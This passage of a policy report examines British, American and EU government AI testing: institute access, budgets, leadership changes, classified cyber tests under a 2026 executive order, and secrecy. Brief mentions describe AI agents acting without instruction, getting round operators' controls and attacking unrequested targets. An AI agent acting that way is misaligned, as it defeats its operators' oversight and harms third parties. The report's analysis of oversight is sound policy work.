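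Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, addressed the problem more directly with three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists them but does not report their outcome. The government rejected another peer's proposal for a "kill switch", arguing, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, that blocking models in Britain would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

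The Lords added provisions on AI agents to the Bill, and MPs debated it in late November. At the start of December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming". According to Mondaq, the science department that first proposed the Bill no longer exists, and the culture department has taken it over. AISI had been part of the science department.

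### The Commons committee's case for a right of access

Parliament's most direct response to the access problem came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has 11 MPs from three parties and is chaired by Labour MP Liam Byrne. The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials.

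The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the resulting report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), on 18 November 2026. The MPs praise AISI but conclude that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". They say it also doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They list ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of safety claims.

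The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out how it would work:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.
- A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits. It could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.
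- The regulator could also require independent verification of a developer's safety claims.
- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support those claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a fresh assessment.

Keeping the regulator separate from AISI encourages developers to cooperate with testing. They let AISI attack their internal monitors partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If the same staff could also stop a product launch, companies might show them only what the law required. But a separate regulator would have to hire its own technical staff or depend heavily on AISI's, and people with these skills are scarce.

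The proposal on verification matters more for donors. A committee of MPs has now accepted that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access and has proposed a legal remedy, which would greatly benefit nonprofits. A stronger state would use its power to give them access, whereas the redundancy argument assumes it would leave them less to do.

It is less clear who would pay. The Society for Computers & Law's account mentions no funding scheme. The committee hopes that checking AI systems, known as AI assurance, will become a major British export industry, which suggests that it expects commercial firms to do much of the work. If developers chose and paid those firms, the firms would have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies. Donors might then find that nonprofits had legal access but no money to use it, or were competing with well-paid firms for the same staff.

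The government does not appear to have formally replied to the report yet. On 23 September, eight weeks before the report came out, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and he made this one of four principles for an international agreement. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

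### Enforcement against companies abroad

The committee concedes that even a strong British statute would face a difficulty, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The MPs describe those firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

Britain does have leverage through access to its market. Stuart Harvey, a software executive, suggested to IT Pro that the government make transparency a condition of operating in the country. A company that wants British customers would then have to open its models to inspection. EU law reaches American developers in roughly the same way.

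Smith doubts that Britain can press developers very hard. British companies need the newest models quickly, not least to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and a developer that dislikes the terms can release its model in Britain late or never. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures support her argument only modestly. Britain had no frontier AI law, so much of its 7% must have another cause, and the additional four points in the EU seem acceptable if the law there makes models noticeably safer.

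A threat to close the market is also weakest before release, when the developer has no British sales of that model to lose. It would not have removed the pressure on the companies in September either. With a statute in force, Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking British law and defying the White House, which had already shown that it could stop the company from supplying foreigners altogether. A legal duty might still help a little, since a company could tell Washington that it had no choice, but a British fine would have to be very large to outweigh an American export ban.

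The committee's international proposal addresses that pressure more directly. The committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation between governments on access to models. An agreement with Washington on when AISI receives American models would bind the government that reportedly interrupted its access. But in September Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so Britain may have to settle for a narrower bilateral deal.

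## The US testing centre: renamed twice, without a permanent director

The US centre was set up in November 2023, the same month as its British counterpart, as a result of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its original job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible development. It had no regulatory powers and tested models by agreement with their developers. The American and British institutes published a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, according to UK AISI.

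In January 2025, in his first week back in office, Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that had created the centre, but the centre survived. A staffing memo came closer to ending it. On the administration's first day, the Office of Personnel Management suggested that federal agencies consider dismissing their probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits and much easier to fire than other civil servants. *On the US AI Safety Institute* notes that virtually everyone at the centre was on probation. The office later added a paragraph saying that it was not ordering dismissals, and the centre escaped them. The memo doesn't seem to have been about AI testing. It put the centre at risk because the centre was new, and any new state tester would face the same risk.

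### What changed in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's statement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, which is otherwise critical of Biden's AI policy, had argued a few months earlier that most of the institute's staff worried about catastrophic risks and had little interest in policing what chatbots say.

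The mission did change, though. The new list of tasks omits transparency, reliability and safety benchmarks, which were among the old aims. The centre kept its place in NIST, its voluntary agreements with developers, and its tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick added assessments of foreign AI systems, including searches for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. He also told the centre to guard against foreign regulation that the administration considers excessive.

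That last task conflicts with testing, because finding an American model dangerous would give other governments a reason for the regulation the centre is supposed to resist. Nonprofit evaluators do not have this conflict, though nobody has shown that it has influenced the centre's results.

Some outsiders welcomed the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the centre's focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed that the administration understood the need for both innovation and security. He asked Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards commerce. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: wider use of AI in the American economy, favourable conditions for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection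 of American AI from adversaries. Tests for dangerous abilities fit under secure deployment, but the list does not name them.

Developers remained interested in the renamed centre. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* confirms the Microsoft agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden years. The new name and the rapid growth in what models could do may each have made it easier for companies to sign, but it is hard to tell which mattered more.

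The 2025 change took little away from donors worried about biological weapons or hacking, but more from those who care whether models are transparent or reliable in everyday use. Critics of biased models had a similar loss when Britain renamed its institute.

### The second renaming

Trump signed an order in late September 2026 telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. Researchers use the term for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, but according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order applies it to the technologies that federal law already calls AI.

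By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens with the same sentence as the older version on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page, except for the centre's name and the change from "AI" to "SI". The tasks listed below it closely match the 2025 list. This renaming is therefore very weak evidence of instability.

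### Three heads in four months

The changes of leadership matter more. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Accounts differ on whether it fired him or asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says he left after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. The reports describe a political quarrel and don't mention any complaint about his work, though it is reasonable to worry about a tester who recently worked for a company he will be testing.

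Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, which gives no reason for it. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, when the Associated Press published a report on it, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

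Even so, the centre had strong staff. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent among the best in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds evaluators, but that gives Transformer no obvious reason to flatter a government body.

### A budget of $10 million

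The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much, because it counts about $15 million for the American centre this year. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

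Funding has stayed level for three years under two presidents, but the work has grown. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the final answer, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. That can miss a serious mistake along the way, so someone has to examine every step the agent took, which is slower and probably more expensive.

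The $10 million is also small compared with what donors spend. Epoch AI lists more than twice as much from Coefficient Giving alone, though that total may cover several years. The size of the state's budget is a good argument against further donations to evaluators in Britain, but a poor one in the United States.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector, and that he wants to bring them into government for limited tours of duty.

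### Which publications stopped, and which did not

In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order on model testing that Trump had signed the week before. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies in private.

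Officials had already made the centre take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some of them saw the halt as a dispute over control, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation and were giving a new group work that the centre already did. OpenAI sided with the centre and published a proposal to give it more resources and responsibilities. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger inspector, but OpenAI may have preferred a civilian tester it knew to security agencies that might delay its products.

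The halt was not total. On 17 July NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a Chinese company's open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The centre and the British institute jointly produced a second assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered a model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released on 16 July.

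Nobody has published the text of the June instruction. It may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. The assessments that appeared after June compared Chinese models with American ones already on sale, and contained nothing about American models not yet released. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news included no model assessment later than the one on Kimi K3.

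The centre continued to publish other work. On Friday 16 October it issued guidance, written with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, on incidents during the training and testing of AI models. ExecutiveGov describes ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents act without instruction and get round their operators' controls, including watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. ABC News' statement three weeks later that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But the guidance is advice for developers and contains no findings about how any particular model behaved.

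Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, according to ABC News, which does not name them. In a letter of 3 August, five Senate Democrats asked the administration a related question, how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

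The British institute has partly filled the gap in public knowledge, and its reports are the main public source on what government testers found in the newest American models. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered but none from the American centre. The centre may have found some and reported them privately.

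### Reporting to the White House

ABC News reported that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked not to be named to protect current staff. The story does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. "Informally" could mean anything from an occasional phone call to approval of every report, so the practical effect is hard to judge.

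Critics fear that political appointees will alter the centre's findings, or mute them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the centre's work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects mainly to the secrecy. He told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

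Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point about prominence, because the centre had little influence while it kept its distance. Earlier in the year, the administration blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities, but Transformer found that the decision came from a contest among the president's advisers in which those tests counted for little. Testers with direct access to the White House might at least have been heard.

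The hope of more money is less convincing. Congress sets the centre's appropriation, and ABC News still gave it as $10 million in November.

The fear of altered findings also goes beyond the evidence. The changes of name and leadership are public, and so is the lack of new model assessments. Several outlets have reported that the White House removed a director. But no one has shown that officials altered a finding, and ABC News does not attribute any such claim to its two sources. The concern about muting is different, because holding back a report mutes it completely, whatever the motive.

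If someone altered a finding, outsiders would struggle to notice while the reports remained unpublished. The developer might know, because it may have seen the original result. British staff would probably notice a change to a joint assessment like the one on Kimi K3. A nonprofit that tested the same model could also expose a suspiciously mild report, so a second evaluator is useful even when the first has plenty of money and access.

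### The Super Intelligence Force

Besides the centre, the government now has a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to advise on how the government should handle the technology. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and has 120 days to finish, until about 12 February 2027.

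At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The council appears to include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. According to TechRadar, the force will also review how AI companies report breaches, and the White House could extend the force's work or transfer it elsewhere.

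Most of these subjects overlap with the centre's. The force may rely on the centre's staff, who have the testing experience, and could recommend giving them more money and authority. It could equally recommend moving more of the testing to security agencies. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that findings would then probably no longer be published. Toh thinks the choice of Clayton already shows a move towards treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

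### Whether the centre will last

The centre has survived a change of president, the loss of its founding order and the threat to its probationary staff. It has the same basic appropriation as under Biden and more companies to test. The durability premise is therefore roughly true of the centre's money and technical capacity so far, although its funding was low to begin with, at $10 million a year.

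The centre is not an independent checker. In a few months of 2026 the White House removed its director, had it take down an announcement and stopped it from publishing assessments. None of this required a vote in Congress. The administration may have had sound security reasons for some of it, but a donor still has to plan for a government tester that keeps working while the public learns almost nothing about American models.

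The British institute is a less reliable backup than it looks, because it and the US centre can fail at the same time. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, reportedly asked developers to withhold models from British testers. If both reports are right, within about four months the same office limited what the US centre could publish and what the British institute could see.

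An American nonprofit is better protected against this failure. The White House cannot dismiss its director or edit its website, and nothing suggests that the June instruction applied outside the government. A developer could still refuse to give it models, but a nonprofit that already has a model and the right to publish can keep reporting while the centre is silent. The risk that the government will silence the centre is therefore a stronger reason to fund nonprofit testers than the risk of losing access to models, which may well stop both testers at once.

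Congress could make the centre more secure. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish it in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect. A House rule currently caps the figure at $20 million, according to Transformer. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

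Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a more ambitious bill, under which the centre would license private organisations to audit AI developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As in the British committee's plan, a stronger government body would create more work for independent checkers. The draft would also limit what individual states can regulate, which most Democrats oppose, and it has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

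A law would make the centre harder to abolish, and might help it recruit people who don't want to join an office that could be closed. But a president could still replace the director or withhold a report unless Congress also protected the director's position and required publication, with exceptions for dangerous details. According to Transformer, the smaller bill mainly lets the centre continue its present work with more stability and a little more money.

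According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Obernolte's bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress sits in January, but it has had Democratic support, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, has said that she would have backed the larger budget. The new committees will also be able to subpoena the centre's unpublished assessments, though by then many of the models assessed will have been on sale for months.

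## US testing agreements and the classified tests of Executive Order 14409

The US centre gets access to American models through voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that the centre has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

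NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which the centre can evaluate a model before its release, assess it again afterwards, and do research with the developer. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI also gets such versions for its cyber tests. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts convened by the centre. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where cleared experts can compare a model's answers with secret government information about weapons or cyberattacks.

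By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If it did them all after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month, which is respectable for such a small budget. The total isn't directly comparable with the British institute's 30 or so models, because the centre may have evaluated the same model more than once.

The public has seen little of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations it had published. There seem to be no more than a handful of known reports, such as the joint test of OpenAI's o1 and the assessments of Chinese models. In June, officials told the centre to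 stop publishing assessments. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved much of the authority over cyber testing to security agencies. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. NIST, the centre's parent, is one of several bodies they have to consult. The order gave them 60 days to set up the following process:

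1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the defence department. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
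3. **Access.** A developer that takes part lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the US government's turn in the third step comes before the model goes to any other trusted partner, which is earlier than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe. The White House's reported September request about British testers similarly put the US government first. No source reports whether officials considered AISI a trusted partner under the order.

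The order is at least as much about defence as about checking developers. Section 2 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, and it does not require anyone to publish results. It also provides no new money, so agencies have to rely on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

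### What remains voluntary

Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a president cannot create such a requirement by executive order without a statute behind it. A developer can therefore refuse to submit a model, even if it has submitted earlier ones.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that one part of the scheme isn't voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He argues that the NSA decides which models are covered, using a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. His objection holds for a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased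 model. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, although a company might worry about what a future government would do with it.

Companies have stronger reasons to cooperate than the order gives them. De Mooy recalls that in the eight weeks after the signing, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. She suspects that developers comply because resisting would hurt them more. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, says that a standing government veto over new models "is already the status quo".

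If she is right, US government testers have better access than the word "voluntary" suggests, and better than a nonprofit could get by asking. But the White House holds this power, and the testers benefit from it only when the White House wants them to. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

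*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA also wants to acquire the best commercial AI faster for its own use, according to *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026). Its work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it would like to have models that are alarmingly good at hacking. This gives the NSA a reason unrelated to public safety to keep its measurements secret, though it does not make them wrong.

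### The framework that the White House has not released

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, according to a White House official. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News also received confirmation that the document was final, but no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

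Some secrecy was inevitable because the benchmark is classified, but the White House went further. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report from tportal citing Axios, relays an official's remark that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Only developers and researchers who needed the criteria for covered models and the methods of assessment would receive them.

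OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to the same report, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* found that they and Meta had not seen details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. It also noted that a company not invited to the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

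CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework as of 10 September, and no public version appears to have followed by early December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the agencies have tested under it, whether any developer has refused, or whether the 30 days are enough.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The case for classified tests is strong when a tester needs information that only cleared staff may see, as with biological weapons. Third Way argues that safety evaluations must therefore involve the intelligence community and other agencies whose classified information could change a decision about releasing a model. No nonprofit has this information, and one that obtained it could not publish a test that used it.

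On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The omission is easy to defend, because naming a weak system before its users can replace it would help criminals. But it also means that a bank cannot tell from the statement whether its own systems are affected, and an outside cryptographer cannot check the agencies' assessment of the threat.

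Secrecy does more harm when a developer makes a public claim about its model. Suppose a company announces that its new model is safer than the last one, and a classified test shows the opposite. The government can ask for changes in private, and the company may well make them, but customers, investors and legislators still have only the company's claim. AISI published its worrying results on GPT-6 Astra, but if the NSA had found the same thing under the order, it would have had no duty to tell anyone. Breaking Defense notes that even the developer may not learn the result.

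Secrecy also makes the government's mistakes harder to notice. A threshold for review that is too high lets dangerous models escape it, while one that is too low delays harmless models. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called the definition of a covered model one of the consequential questions the order left open, and outsiders still cannot see the answer. The Congressional Research Service warns that keeping sensitive details of many models in federal systems also creates a target for attackers.

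De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before its release and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects that this review keeps too much secret. Under American export controls, the government has long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under the rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants it to publish categories of dangerous AI capability in the same way, set a maximum length for the review, and allow release by default when the time runs out. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

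None of this would tell an attacker how to misuse a model. A published threshold might help a developer stay just below it, and a simple measure such as the computing power used in training makes this easier, because later training can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. De Mooy proposes treating the published threshold as a first filter and keeping the detailed tests that follow secret. That seems right, and publishing the yearly figures would be harmless under almost any threshold.

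The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the reported halt in the centre's publications in June and noted that the halt came soon after an order for classified benchmarks. A member of Congress can at least request a classified briefing, but cannot then repeat its contents to correct a company.

### A second assessor with security clearances

Mingyan Liu makes a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process has the expertise and the standing to catch an error. Liu argues that this makes the whole framework less credible, even to people who accept that the tests have to be secret.

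To address this, she proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres. These are private organisations, often run by a university or a nonprofit, that work for a government agency under a long-term contract. She names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The defence department would designate such centres to assess models as third parties, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way.

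The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the defence department. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu admits that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because so much is already in place.

The centres would be less independent of the government. The defence department would pay the assessors, and it also oversees the NSA, whose judgement they would be reviewing. An engineer at Lincoln Laboratory could still find a badly designed test and say so, which would be valuable, but the laboratory seems less likely to contradict its main customer publicly. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for a centre of this kind under the Commerce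 Department. That might work better, because the assessor's budget would come from a different department.

Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access, all chosen without a public rule. A nonprofit evaluator could presumably apply if the criteria were public and rewarded useful security work, but the order describes the partners as a way to protect critical infrastructure, not as a check on developers.

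Others doubt that the United States needs a large set of outside assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for mandatory testing by the centre, argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This is a serious point in favour of the redundancy argument. But the commentary also warns that the proposal would let a developer release its model if the centre missed the deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staffing. The centre's funding is $10 million a year, so the requirement would not be very strong.

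Federally funded centres would improve the quality of secret tests without making them public. A donor-funded evaluator can publish what it finds in a model, though it cannot tell whether the NSA chose the right threshold.

### Which risks a donor-funded test can cover

The access premise holds fairly well in the United States, where agreements with five developers allow even classified testing. Nonprofits have no comparable security arrangements, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using those evaluators. Companies could do the same to the government, though few would want to risk it. The main doubt is whether the testing covers all frontier developers, since Meta was not among the five and the NSA has not said who takes part in its programme.

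The order's benchmark tests only hacking. The centre's own agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons, but neither programme is known to test whether a model manipulates its users, which FAR.AI tested in its work on Gemini. A benchmark of cyber capability also measures only what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies. Those agents were dangerous partly because they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and a score for hacking ability reveals little about that tendency.

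The disclosure premise fails almost completely for American models. The NSA's results are classified, most of the centre's are unpublished, and the framework governing the tests is also withheld.

Donor-funded tests are a poor substitute for government ones when the risk is biological weapons, attacks on well-defended government systems or codebreaking, because nonprofits lack the classified evidence. A donor worried about these risks would probably achieve more by campaigning for the centre's budget than by funding weaker versions of its tests.

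Some work in this area can still be made public. In October 2026 Scale AI, a commercial firm that builds tests for governments and companies, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. Its 600 realistic questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis, have answers that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. More worryingly, models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

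Scale keeps the test data out of circulation so that developers can't train their models on it. This is much less secretive than classification, and any nonprofit could do the same. The project shows that a public finding about chemical risk is possible, but also that a commercial firm can produce one with the government's help and without a donor. However, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and it is unlikely to commission a test of whether its own threshold is too lenient.

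Donors have a clearer role in testing for manipulation, deception and attacks that nobody requested. These tests rarely need classified knowledge, and no US government tester currently publishes such findings about American models. AISI publishes some, so a donor-funded test is the only public outside check when AISI doesn't have the model, as with Mythos 5.1, or doesn't test for these behaviors. To report before release, donor-funded testers still need a developer willing to give them access.

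Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House has excluded open-weight models from the voluntary security tests, while Cairncross wants American ones to become a leading choice around the world. A nonprofit can test these models without permission from the developer or the government, and neither can cut off its access. But unless the developer shares a model beforehand, the results come too late to stop its release, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

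## The EU AI Office: a public body that can compel access

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, a 2024 law, against companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August 2026.

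AISI and the US centre have to ask developers for their models. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

### From a request for documents to a recall

If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its new model would be of little use to hackers, it can start with an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. The Commission can then request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. *Article 91*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for misleading or incomplete answers.

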